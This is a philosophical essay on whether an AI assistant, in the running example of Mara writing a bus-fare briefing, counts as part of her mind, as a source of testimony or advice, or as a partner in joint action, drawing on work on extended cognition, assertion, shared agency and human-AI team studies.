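Mara's AI assistant doesn't give her a feeling of how sure to be, so the nearest substitute is a word such as "probably" or a stated percentage. These are useful only if they match how often the assistant is right. Suppose Mara checks 100 claims that the assistant called probable and 100 that it stated flatly. If 80 of the first group and 98 of the second are true, she can treat "probably" as a reason to check. If 89 in each group are true, the word doesn't help her decide what to check, although the assistant is just as accurate overall. Researchers call a source well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often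 it is right. Training helps determine how cautiously a model words its answers, so without a test like this she can't tell whether a hedge reflects a doubtful claim or only a cautious style. The result may also differ by subject, for example between bus fares and tax law.

Mara has a track record to rely on too, but it is shorter and less stable than Inga's. Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it gave a date in the nineteenth century. In July it answered 1502. They take this to mean that it had learned from its mistake. That may be so, but they report the wrong answer as 1802 in one place and 1815 in another, which suggests that chance may have played a part. Either way, a list of the system's weaknesses made in March would have been partly out of date by the summer. The company can also replace the model overnight, perhaps with a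 better one, and Mara's experience with the old one would then be an uncertain guide. Brains change too, but rarely that suddenly unless the person falls ill.

Mara can also ask the assistant to explain itself. In 2023, Bard attributed a summary of one of Clark's books partly to online articles and essays. When Heersmink and colleagues asked which ones, it said it couldn't help with that. Both chatbots also supplied references to publications that don't exist. An assistant that searches the web can now link to the pages it used, so Mara can open them, but the links don't show why it chose those pages. Any reason it gives is more text from the same hidden process, and she can't assume that it describes what happened. People's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable in the same way.

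In one respect the assistant is easier to test than a brain. Without understanding the model, Mara can ask the assistant a question in two fresh conversations, changing a single word, and compare the answers. She can't do this with her own memory, because the first attempt to remember affects the second. She could also have the assistant search her notes once as a supporter of fare caps and once as an opponent, and see which pages turn up in only one of the searches.

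How much she needs such tests depends on what she uses the assistant for. In (a) she wrote the notes, so she will usually recognise a passage that doesn't say what the assistant claims. The danger is that the assistant will leave out a relevant page, which neither confident wording nor a link would reveal. In (b) she knows the subject, so she can notice some of the errors herself, provided she reads the text. In (c) she has the least protection because most of the claims are new to her. As Heersmink and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't know a subject may be unable to tell when a chatbot has made something up. If she has to check everything, though, she may be treating the report as she would treat a colleague's.

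Even if the assistant had none of these safeguards, that would not show that it was outside Mara's mind. Otto's own failing memory has lost most of what made it safe to rely on, and he may feel sure of things it gets wrong, but it is still his memory. Opacity therefore doesn't prevent an assistant from being part of someone's mind, though it does make it risky to let one become part of it. Unlike Otto, who had no choice about the memory he was born with, Mara can decide how far to rely on her assistant, so it makes sense for her to find out where it goes wrong before she stops noticing it.

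## Is what an AI says better understood as testimony or advice?

Otto accepts whatever he finds in his notebook without checking it. This automatic endorsement is one of the trust conditions, and a careful user of AI seems unable to meet it. Mara seems to be making a mistake if she believes her assistant's claims without checking them, but if she checks them first, she seems to be consulting an outside source.

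*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 paper, concludes that a language model, when used well, is something the user consults rather than part of the user's mind. It argues that such a model is "too capable to be automatically endorsed". But people automatically endorse the answers of a pocket calculator, which is far more capable at arithmetic than they are. The paper's own evidence suggests a better reason, that models tend to state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

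### People check their memories too

An obvious reply is that Inga looks up the museum's opening hours when she isn't sure of them, and nobody concludes from this that her memory is outside her mind.

This reply answers half of the dilemma. When Inga doubts that the museum closes at five, she no longer quite believes it, but the memory that suggested five o'clock is still hers. Similarly, if Mara checks a claim, she doesn't believe it yet, but whatever produced the claim could still be part of her mind. Automatic endorsement is a good test of whether a stored sentence is already someone's belief, but a poor test of whether a process is part of their thinking. Rotating a Tetris shape to see whether it fits can be part of a player's thinking, even though the player has nothing to endorse until the shape has turned.

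The other half of the dilemma is also weak, because it may be foolish not to check a belief, but it is still a belief. Otto would be unwise to trust a notebook full of errors, but if he did, its entries would still guide him as Inga's memories guide her. Taken literally, then, the dilemma implies that an assistant can become part of a careless person's mind but not a careful person's, which is odd but not contradictory.

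Mara can also test the assistant on one kind of question and stop checking those answers once it has done well, as Wooden may have done with Nell and names. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* allows for something similar with its category of "adaptive extension", in which the user's endorsement is calibrated (matched to how reliable the system is) rather than automatic. But a sensible person also has calibrated trust in her colleagues, so this kind of trust doesn't show whether the assistant is more like Mara's memory or more like the analyst at the next desk. To decide that, it helps to look at what happens when she believes the analyst.

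### Taking someone's word for it

In philosophy, relying on testimony means accepting information on someone's say-so, as when a person follows a stranger's directions to the station. Philosophers disagree about what makes this reasonable.

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman have defended assurance views, on which a speaker provides evidence but also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says and invites the listener to trust her. Suppose Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open, and she says that it is. On these views, if he finds it shut, he can complain to her.

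Reliability views emphasize whether the source is dependable. Jennifer Lackey's best-known example is a creationist teacher who teaches the theory of evolution accurately without believing it. Her pupils can gain knowledge from her lessons even though she doesn't have that knowledge herself.

If a testifier needn't believe what she says, why couldn't a machine testify? Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, credit this question to Billy Wheeler. Lackey herself reserves testimony for persons, because only they have intentions, desires and goals. Ernest Sosa, by contrast, treats testimony as a kind of instrument reading, with language as the instrument. In his view, we learn from people, as from clocks, because what they say reliably indicates the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so if testimony gave us knowledge only because it is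 generally reliable, it would give us none.

Sanford Goldberg also cares about reliability but sharply separates people from instruments. Sam takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2°C. His belief is only as good as his grounds for trusting the thermometer, such as its record or its maker's name. When he believes Penny, the quality of his belief also depends on how well she formed hers. If she was careless, his belief is worse, even if asking her was sensible. Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, therefore holds that the process that produces a belief extends from one person into another when we rely on testimony, but does not extend into an instrument when we rely on one.

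This is almost the reverse of Otto's case, where the extension runs into an object. Goldberg asks which processes matter when we assess a belief, not where a mind ends, so he need not disagree with Clark and Chalmers. But on his view, calling something testimony doesn't automatically put it outside a person's thinking. The name Nell murmurs is testimony on any of these accounts, and she still has a fair claim to be part of her husband's memory for names. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* goes further and considers an account of testimony that is based on whole systems of people and drops the usual demands on individual speakers and hearers.

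One could defend Goldberg's contrast by saying that a thermometer's makers vouch for it in general, whereas Penny vouches for this particular claim. Freiman and Miller respond with a story about a Constable Azoulay, who is on patrol, wonders how his wife is, and asks a paperboy. The question passes through a woman hanging out her laundry and a neighbour to the wife, whose answer, "I'm fine," comes back the same way. The people in between vouch only for relaying the message correctly, a role much like an instrument's, yet the constable learns from the paperboy's testimony that his wife is fine.

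The story supports the idea of machine testimony less than it seems to, because the chain starts with someone who vouches for the claim. When Mara's assistant answers from its training alone, nobody can say who started the chain. Thousands of people may have written something that affected the answer, and perhaps none of them made the claim it contains.

### Can an AI assert anything?

Testimony normally takes the form of assertion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines as the act of claiming that something is the case. If an assistant can't make such claims, its output can't be testimony in the ordinary sense, even if it looks like testimony.

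In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an AI system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement reflects the idea that assertion is a social practice in which people who break the rules can expect sanctions. A model that has only been through pretraining fails the first requirement because it just continues text. They accept that further training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but think such a model still fails the second requirement.

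Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement seems right for assertion in the full sense. One could object that users do punish chatbots, for example by clicking a thumbs-down button, which may lead the developers to change a later model. But this is closer to returning a faulty thermometer than to telling Penny that you won't ask her again, since the assistant has no standing with Mara that it could lose and try to win back.

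Freiman and Miller offer a weaker category, quasi-testimony. A machine's words qualify if its designers made them resemble testimony closely enough and the words conform to a rule borrowed from human testimony, such as the rule that airport announcements should be accurate. A user can then have justified expectations of the machine, beyond having noticed that it is usually right. The designers can also betray those expectations. For example, Freiman and Miller say that callers may hear they are third in the queue because the designers chose that number to stop them hanging up.

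Freiman and Miller also listed four differences between humans and machines: machines don't make playful assertions, they keep to scripts and set contexts, they make different kinds of mistakes, and they have no moral worth. They expected these differences to last as long as machines were digital and ran on code. Language models are digital and run on code, but they easily joke and change the subject, so the first two differences have largely disappeared. Their fluency does not change the fourth difference, which matters most to assurance views.

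If the assistant can't take responsibility for what it says, perhaps people can. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strong. If Mara has checked 200 of the assistant's claims about bus timetables and found 197 of them true, she has a reason to believe the next one, whether or not anyone accepts responsibility for it. But she has no one to hold to account if it is false. The paper is more convincing when it warns that AI can leave nobody answerable for a claim, or make people answerable for claims they never made.

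*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* doubts that we can treat a chatbot's owners as the real speakers, because we can't make sense of a conversation without attributing commitments to the chatbot itself. If the assistant tells Mara that a scheme has closed and later describes it as running, she will say the assistant contradicted itself, not that its makers did. This describes well how people talk to chatbots, but people also say a satnav has changed its mind, and that doesn't make the satnav responsible for anything.

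Other philosophers look for a category between asserting and merely producing words. *Chatting with Bots* proposes, based on how assertion develops in human beings, that chatbots make "proto-assertions". Fintan Mallory argues that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning, but that we can learn from it by playing a game of make-believe in which it does. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) calls the output "derivative testimony", because it derives from people's testimony but the model does not itself testify. On this account, we should expect training to preserve the general patterns in what people say better than it preserves who said it and what later counted against it. Mara's assistant might therefore reproduce the received opinion on fare caps accurately but leave out the correction that one transport department issued a year later.

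*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes the opposite view, that we already treat AI's factual claims as testimony. We check them where we can and adjust our trust where we can't, but the paper argues that "calibrated trust is still trust in testimony". However, Sam can also check a thermometer and adjust his trust in it, so calibrating our trust in a source doesn't show what kind of source it is.

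Marsili's *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* suggests that an AI's words satisfy different accounts of assertion to different degrees. This is probably the most anyone can say about assertion in general. The differences still matter for Mara, because her assistant can come close to what reliability views require while providing none of what assurance views describe.

### Neither a witness nor a thermometer

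The assistant doesn't fit the category of instruments well either. A thermometer shows a number from which its user works out what to believe, whereas an assistant produces sentences she can believe as they stand. Ori Freiman has therefore proposed a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs people get from machines that use language. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, replies that the category is so far only a sketch, because it lacks an account of when such beliefs are justified.

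Iizuka instead classifies the belief by what the user does with the output. Someone who sees a clock showing six seconds past 1:55 usually believes that it is about five to two, so she has interpreted the reading rather than accepted it exactly. A person can treat sentences in the same way. If the assistant writes that a fare cap raised passenger numbers by 12%, Mara regards it as a testifier if she accepts the figure, and as an instrument if she concludes only that somebody has probably published a study of that cap.

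This explains why people's intuitions about AI vary so much, since the same person can switch between the two from one minute to the next. It also somewhat weakens the endorsement dilemma, because it is ordinary to use a sentence without taking it at face value, and doing so needn't involve checking it. But Iizuka's distinction only describes Mara's attitude, so she can't use it to decide which attitude to take.

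### Staying on guard

People can guard against being misinformed even when they can't verify a claim. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues call this epistemic vigilance. We consider whether the source knows the subject and means well, and whether the claim fits with what we already believe.

Iizuka calculates how much such a filter could achieve. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true, and the user correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. She accepts 54 true claims and 4 false ones, so about 93% of her new beliefs are true. In general, if the source is right with probability *a* and the user judges correctly with probability *b*, the share of her new beliefs that are true is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

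The result depends heavily on *b*. If Mara is new to a subject and judges only six claims in ten correctly, she accepts 36 true claims and 16 false ones, and the figure drops to 69%. Iizuka also warns that nobody knows whether filters that people developed for other people work on AI, whose falsehoods may not come with the same signs. Several of the usual cues do seem to work worse:

- **Motive.** Mara discounts what a bus company's lobbyist tells her about subsidies. The assistant owns no buses and wants no contract, so this cue gives her no reason for suspicion. Its trained dispositions can slant its answers all the same, and the company behind it has interests of its own.
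- **Reputation.** An analyst who invents a source and gets caught will find it hard to regain her colleagues' trust, which gives her a reason not to do it. The assistant has no such reason. Its maker has a reputation to protect, but that reputation rests on millions of conversations and says little about rural buses.
- **Other experts' opinions.** A layperson can ask whether other specialists respect an adviser. Heersmink and colleagues, drawing on work by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, point out that some expert understands how most instruments work and can vouch for their readings, whereas nobody can vouch in this way for everything a language model produces.
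- **Manner.** The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that we may normally believe an intelligible message, because it suggests a rational source, and rational sources tend towards the truth. A chatbot is just as intelligible when it is wrong.

Track record works better, although Heersmink and colleagues note that a model may be less reliable on subjects that its training data barely cover, and users can't see which those are. The content itself remains the most useful cue. Without knowing anything about the assistant's character, Mara can ask whether a claim fits with what she knows and whether another source confirms it. She can still weigh the claim itself well, which is how people are supposed to treat advice.

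### Advice doesn't need a witness

A testifier offers a claim to accept, while an adviser offers a recommendation to weigh. "The cap ended in March" is true or false, and a hearer who can't check it must decide whether to take the speaker's word. "Start with the pensioners" can be good or bad advice, depending on what the briefing is for, but it isn't true or false. Iizuka similarly notes that people who ask ChatGPT for a slogan or for help with the plot of a novel don't need its answer to be a fact.

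Good advice usually comes with reasons that people can assess for themselves. Suppose the assistant recommends against a flat fare because it would help people who make long journeys more than people who make short ones. Mara can follow that argument and see that it is sound, regardless of who or what produced it or whether anyone vouches for it. So doubts about whether an AI can assert anything, which are serious for testimony, matter much less for advice.

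The problems of relying on testimony don't disappear when we treat what an AI says as advice, because most advice rests on facts. If the assistant adds that rural passengers mostly make short journeys, Mara has to check this or take its word for it. Advice can also mislead by what it leaves out. An assistant whose training has made it cautious might suggest three modest reforms and never mention abolishing fares, and Mara could weigh the three well without noticing the omission. A good human adviser would know what her client is trying to achieve, and a solicitor who gave negligent advice might have to pay compensation. Calling an AI an "adviser" can suggest this kind of responsibility even where nobody has taken it on.

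### Mara's assistant as witness and adviser

In (a), when the assistant retrieves passages from Mara's notes about fare caps, neither description fits well. Mara wrote the notes herself last spring, so if she is taking anyone's word, it is her own. The assistant acts more like an instrument, except that by returning four passages it suggests that these are the ones that matter, and she normally accepts this without thinking about it. If it goes on to summarise them ("You concluded that caps work"), it supplies something like testimony about her own opinions. She is unusually well placed to check the summary, but she asked because she had forgotten.

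Use (b) is harder to describe as testimony, because the suggested sentence is for Mara to say to someone else and isn't addressed to her. When she accepts "Fare caps should be extended with care" and sends the briefing, she asserts it to her readers and has to answer for it. Butlin and Viebahn discuss using AI to produce assertions on a person's behalf, and this is a modest example. The assistant is like a speechwriter, who may write a claim for a minister to make without telling the minister that it is true.

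The adviser model suits (b) when Mara reads each suggestion and considers whether it is what she wants to say. On a busy morning she accepts the sentence without considering it, as one might accept testimony, although nobody has told her anything. She isn't being gullible, since she may hardly have noticed that there was a claim to believe. If the sentence becomes her opinion, that is because she has said it. This is much closer to how her own half-formed phrases become opinions as she writes, which is a reason to keep cognitive extension open as a description of (b).

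Testimony fits (c) best, since Mara will believe many of the claims just because they are in the report. But no one gives her the assurance that a colleague would give, which Moran and Hinchman consider the most important element of testimony. The assistant isn't just a messenger like the paperboy, because it selects, shortens and rewords what it passes on. Parts of the report are plainly advice, such as a recommendation to copy one country's scheme, and she can weigh that advice only if she first believes the facts it rests on.

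Mara can improve her position by opening the sources. If a transport ministry states that its scheme carried 40,000 passengers last year, someone is answerable for the figure, and she can take the ministry's word for it. For the claims she traces this way, she no longer needs the assistant's testimony, only its advice about what to read.

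## Is today's AI enough of an agent to be a partner?

Even if the research in (c) stays outside Mara's mind, the assistant isn't necessarily her partner. A railway timetable is outside her mind too, but she doesn't work with it as she does with a colleague. A partner has to be an agent that pursues an aim together with her. Philosophers have set out what this requires of two people, so we can check an assistant against those requirements.

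### Walking together

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's best-known example of acting together is two people walking together. Strangers on a crowded pavement also adjust their pace and avoid collisions, but they aren't walking together. A central question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* is whether the concepts we use for one person acting alone are enough to explain the difference.

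Michael Bratman, whose conditions Lyre borrowed for Cindy and Bert, thinks they are. By those conditions, two people share an intention to write a briefing if each intends that they write it, because the other does and through plans that mesh, and all this is common knowledge. Two people's plans mesh if they could carry out both, so the plans don't mesh if one person means to recommend keeping fare caps and the other means to recommend scrapping them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman doesn't explicitly require the plans to mesh in fact, only that each person intends them to. Actually writing the briefing together also takes mutual responsiveness, which *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* explains as the shared intention leading to the briefing because each person keeps adjusting her plans and actions to the other's, with the joint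 aim in view.

Mara's assistant does best on responsiveness, since in (b) she and the assistant continually influence each other. In (c) this stops for an hour, as it would if a colleague went off to a library. Meshing is also possible, since an assistant that shows her its plan before it starts will usually change it if she objects.

It is harder to show that the assistant has the required intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If the assistant can't mean anything by "fare cap", it could hardly intend that it and Mara write a briefing together. Other philosophers think that models do form something like intentions, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) cite several arguments for this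 and for similar states in *Where is the Mind?*. If the assistant has no intentions, the common knowledge requirement isn't met either, because Mara can't know about intentions that don't exist.

An AI that fails Bratman's conditions could still be a partner, because he offers them as sufficient for sharing an intention, not as necessary. He also restricts them to modest sociality, meaning small-scale joint action in which nobody has authority over anybody else. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) includes duets and conversations, but excludes an orchestra with a conductor and a language lesson in which a teacher guides a novice. Mara sets the assistant's task and can call it off, so she is more like the conductor than a duet singer. But the members of an orchestra do play together, so some joint actions must fall outside his conditions.

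Gilbert's own account is stricter. She holds that two people who walk together have made a joint commitment, which gives each of them obligations to the other. Either one is at fault if they withdraw without the other's agreement. If one turns onto a side street without a word, the other is entitled to complain.

The assistant fails this test in both directions. Mara can close the window in the middle of its sentence without wronging it. If it stops halfway through her report, she can complain to the company, but the assistant hasn't broken an obligation to her. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that in conversations with language models, people keep track of who has committed to what, and only people bear the commitments. A developer could train an assistant to apologise for stopping early, but the apology wouldn't create the obligation, because the assistant has no standing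 to lose.

Some evidence also suggests that models and people disagree about what collaborators are responsible for. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues asked ten language models to assign responsibility to agents in a collaborative task. People judge such cases by actual and counterfactual effort (roughly, how hard each agent tried and what a different effort would have changed). The models relied mainly on how much force each agent had used, and this difference appeared when the collaboration failed, not when it succeeded. The models were judging other agents' work rather than their own, but someone whose project has failed would still want a partner who assigns blame roughly as she does.

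### A junior participant

A father and his three-year-old lay the table together. She carries the spoons, puts two in the wrong place and wanders off before they finish. He isn't using her as a tool, but she probably has no concept of interlocking plans or of the obligations in Gilbert's account. If they are acting together, joint action must have less demanding forms. *Cooperation, Cognition and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* (2025) similarly argues that the evolutionary continuity between humans and other animals counts against the claim that only humans can act jointly.

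Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, apply this thought to AI. They discuss whether future language models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions, in which the participants don't all have the same abilities. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, lists what such an action would need. The machine must have minimal agency, which doesn't require consciousness or the full set of concepts that an adult uses to think about beliefs and reasons. The two participants also need minimal coordination, which has these parts:

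- Anticipation: a participant can predict what the other will do next. This may be automatic and need not involve putting anything into words.
- Commitment: a participant expects the other to play its part, or feels motivated to play her own. One of these is enough, and in the most minimal case only the human has it.
- A shared picture of the world, or an exchange of social information.

Mara's assistant seems to satisfy much of this already. Its suggestions in (b) predict what she might write next, and it has a lot of information about buses. She expects it to finish what it starts.

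However, the condition on commitment is now so weak that it hardly distinguishes a partner from a machine. Mara also expects the office lift to come when she presses the button, and feels let down when it doesn't. If her expectation is enough for commitment, only the conditions on anticipation and minimal agency can distinguish the assistant from the lift.

The comparison with a child is also imperfect. The three-year-old wants to help lay the table and may cry if her father finishes without her. In a few years she will be able to make and break promises about helping. The assistant is far better at research than she is at laying tables, but there is less reason to think that it cares how the research turns out. "Junior" is therefore a fair description of its standing in the joint action, but it is misleading about its skill.

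### Which thing would the partner be?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we can understand the language models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it, and quasi-desires work the same way. Mara's assistant quasi-believes that she is writing about rural buses and quasi-desires to help her, and we can say this without first deciding whether it has a mind or any real beliefs.

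One could object that an assistant's quasi-beliefs are too unstable to be worth mentioning, because a prompt can turn a helpful assistant into a villain. The variation that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks also suggests instability. Chalmers answers that interpretation needs only a consistent core, and Mara will usually find such a core during a morning's work on one briefing.

We can restate Bratman's conditions in these terms. Mara intends that they write the briefing, the assistant quasi-intends it, and each adjusts to the other. This captures much of what people mean when they call an assistant a partner. But Chalmers accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor, yet it is not its owner's partner in any interesting sense. The assistant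 differs from the vacuum cleaner in how many of Mara's plans it can respond to, which is a matter of degree.

The quasi-agent also has to be some particular thing. Beckmann and Butlin set out the candidates that Chalmers considers:

- The model is the abstract function that the architecture and the trained numbers define. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves in wildly different ways across conversations.
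- A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. But one chip can serve many users at once, and a company may process a single conversation in New York, then Texas, then California.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This runs into trouble if the service switches to a different model halfway through.
- A thread is a series of such instances, each of which takes over the record of the conversation from the one before.

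Chalmers prefers the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains his comparison of the thread to the shopping cart on a retail website. Computers around the world implement the cart, yet it is real, keeps its contents and works reliably for customers. The comparison suggests that a thread is substantial enough to be a partner, though it may not sound like it.

Jonathan Birch thinks that the persisting conversation partner is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes one of his reasons, which is that several models may help simulate the same character. Another is that only the transcript and the similarity of the models' weights connect one step with the next, which he considers too weak a connection for psychological continuity.

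Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over. When a model processes a token (a word or part of one), it stores internal results that it reuses for later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicting what follows the 101st token uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin take these links as support for the virtual instance over the thread, because they belong to one model's processing.

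This dispute matters in practice. If the partner is a thread, Mara had one partner find her notes on Monday and a different one, with the same name and manner, do her research on Tuesday. If the memory software passes on a summary, Tuesday's partner is like a new colleague who has read the handover notes. That hardly matters for a job that fits inside one conversation, but it does for a month-long project. A human colleague who makes a promise on Monday is still bound by it on Tuesday, whereas it is unclear what Monday's thread could leave Tuesday's beyond a record of what it said.

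### What a bacterium can do

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think it is a mistake to call today's AI an agent, at least if that means an autonomous agent. They work in a tradition that ties thinking to living, acting bodies, and their model of a simple agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium meets three conditions, and they test ChatGPT against each one.

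The first is individuality. A bacterium's metabolism produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas people produce and maintain ChatGPT. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it isn't clear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the input, the operations that transform it, and hardware that is unaffected by what it processes.

The second condition is normativity. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it has to do to stay alive, so its standards come from its own make-up. ChatGPT doesn't have to keep itself alive, and its standards come from the error measures and ratings that developers use in training. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, it can often identify an error in its earlier output when asked, but it doesn't notice errors unprompted.

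Finally, an agent must be the source of what it does, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient interacts with her surroundings in a way that is good for her, but the nurse is the source of the action. The bacterium meets the condition because it steers itself up the sugar gradient. A language model, by contrast, runs only when prompted, and the prompt, its fixed parameters and some chance determine its output.

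An AI agent with tools and persistent memory looks different from the bare model. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other models. They compare a model that relies on stored notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and recovers some control over his life by writing himself instructions. They accept that such additions make the system more of a source of its own behaviour, so the last condition is the only one that ChatGPT fails just in part. In (c), Mara gives one instruction and the assistant then chooses hundreds of steps, many of them in response to its own search results.

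Memory may also slightly weaken the case against individuality. One of their objections is that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity, but an assistant that writes notes on Monday and acts on them on Tuesday is affected, even though the model's weights stay the same. It still doesn't build or repair itself. The verdict on normativity is the most secure, because nothing bad happens to an assistant if it misses a mistake. This remains true even though developers now train models to evaluate their own reasoning as they go, which helps assistants catch more of their mistakes unprompted.

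Barandiaran and Almendros also had doubts about how well AI agents perform. Errors accumulate without supervision, so a cook who gets 98% of a recipe right can still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is about 36%. The benchmark results they cite as evidence of agents' weakness are now old, and METR's measurements suggest that newer systems can do much longer tasks. But this improvement doesn't refute their argument, because their conditions for agency concern what a system is rather than how well it performs.

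It is less clear that a partner has to meet these conditions. A bacterium meets all three but couldn't help Mara with a briefing. She needs a partner that can follow her plans, form its own and adjust one to the other, and it isn't obvious that this requires a metabolism or a substitute for one. Their point about normativity does help explain the result of Gilbert's test, though, because an assistant for which nothing can go well or badly is unlikely to owe anyone anything.

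Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* discusses a similar view from Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi, James Evans and a co-author, who regard language models as cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent, autonomous agents. If they are right, when Mara discusses fare caps with her assistant, she is drawing on what many other people have written about them. This view fits a factual question in a chat window better than it fits (c), where the assistant, unlike a library, decides what to look up and then acts on its decision.

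The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes the opposite view and describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". As Barandiaran and Almendros report his view, an agent must be able to perform certain actions autonomously, without outside control. They object that this is too liberal, because an action, unlike a mere event, has a purpose. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, for example, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. Even if Floridi is right that an assistant is an agent, his view does little to show that it can be a partner, because working out how someone else's plans fit with one's own seems to require intelligence, which he says such systems lack.

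### Building a thought partner

Engineers can try to build a partner without settling what an agent is. *Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "thought partner" for a system designed to meet people's expectations and make up for their limitations. The paper calls for the system and the user to understand each other, and for both to have a good enough understanding of the world they are working in.

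For the first of these, they propose that the system build an explicit model of the user's goals, beliefs and limits, and update it probabilistically as the user acts. Suppose Mara writes that a flat fare will help the poorest passengers. A program that only continues text might add a supporting sentence, but a thought partner would consider why she thinks so. If her notes suggest that she believes poor passengers make the longest journeys, it would check that belief against the travel data and, if the data contradict it, tell her which assumption is wrong. To do this, it needs separate models of the buses and of Mara's beliefs about them.

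Much of what developers have built since then takes a less direct approach. They have added memory, planning and tools to general-purpose language models, and in November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other services. An assistant with access to Mara's calendar and files has more evidence about what she wants, but that access doesn't by itself provide a model of her beliefs that she could inspect and correct. Such a model would also help meet the second requirement, that she understand the system.

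### Does it work like a team?

If AI were a good partner, one might expect a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, and their results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something. They tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

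A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the experiments used systems that gave a prediction or recommendation and couldn't discuss it.

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied something closer to Mara's situation. They ran an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who had to develop ideas for real product problems. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chatbot based on GPT-4. Compared with people working alone without AI, the quality of the solutions rose as follows:

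| Who worked on the problem | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

If quality roughly follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average solution above about 64% of those from people who worked alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The AI also seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals whatever their background. They also reported more positive feelings about the work.

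These results show that AI can replace some of what a teammate contributes, which isn't quite the same as being a teammate. An excellent marketing handbook might also help a chemist write a more balanced proposal. The quality of the finished proposals doesn't show whether the chatbot was acting with people or supplying them with material. To find that out, we would need to know what happened when plans changed, for example whether the chatbot noticed that someone had dropped an idea and reworked the parts that depended on it.

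Mara could look for the same thing in her own work. In (b), where she and the assistant keep adjusting to each other, they come closest to writing the briefing together. In (c), she receives something more like a commissioned report, unless the assistant comes back to her when it finds that she needs a different question answered.

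## Are there workable positions between part and partner?

An assistant that finishes a sentence Mara has begun is more active than a notebook and more involved in her thinking than a colleague usually is. Some philosophers and psychologists have proposed new categories for such cases. Others think one system can be both a tool for thinking and something like a companion, or can shift between the two depending on what its user does with it.

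### Extended, outsourced or learned

Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), stay closest to Clark and Chalmers. They define a cognitive extender as something physical or virtual outside the body that is coupled with a person and improves her thinking, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is gone. She may then be worse off than before she had it, if her own skill has declined. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

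Extenders lie between systems that do a job independently and methods that a person has learned to use in her own head. Translation can fall anywhere on this range. Someone who hands a program a novel and gets it back in another language has outsourced the work. If she studies the result and learns elegant solutions from it, she no longer needs the program for those. She can also work through the text with the program, leaving it the easy passages and correcting its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count only this joint work as extension. They write it as A[E], a person A extended by a system E, to distinguish it from A + E, a team of two. They think A alone should own what A[E] creates, whereas a team would share it.

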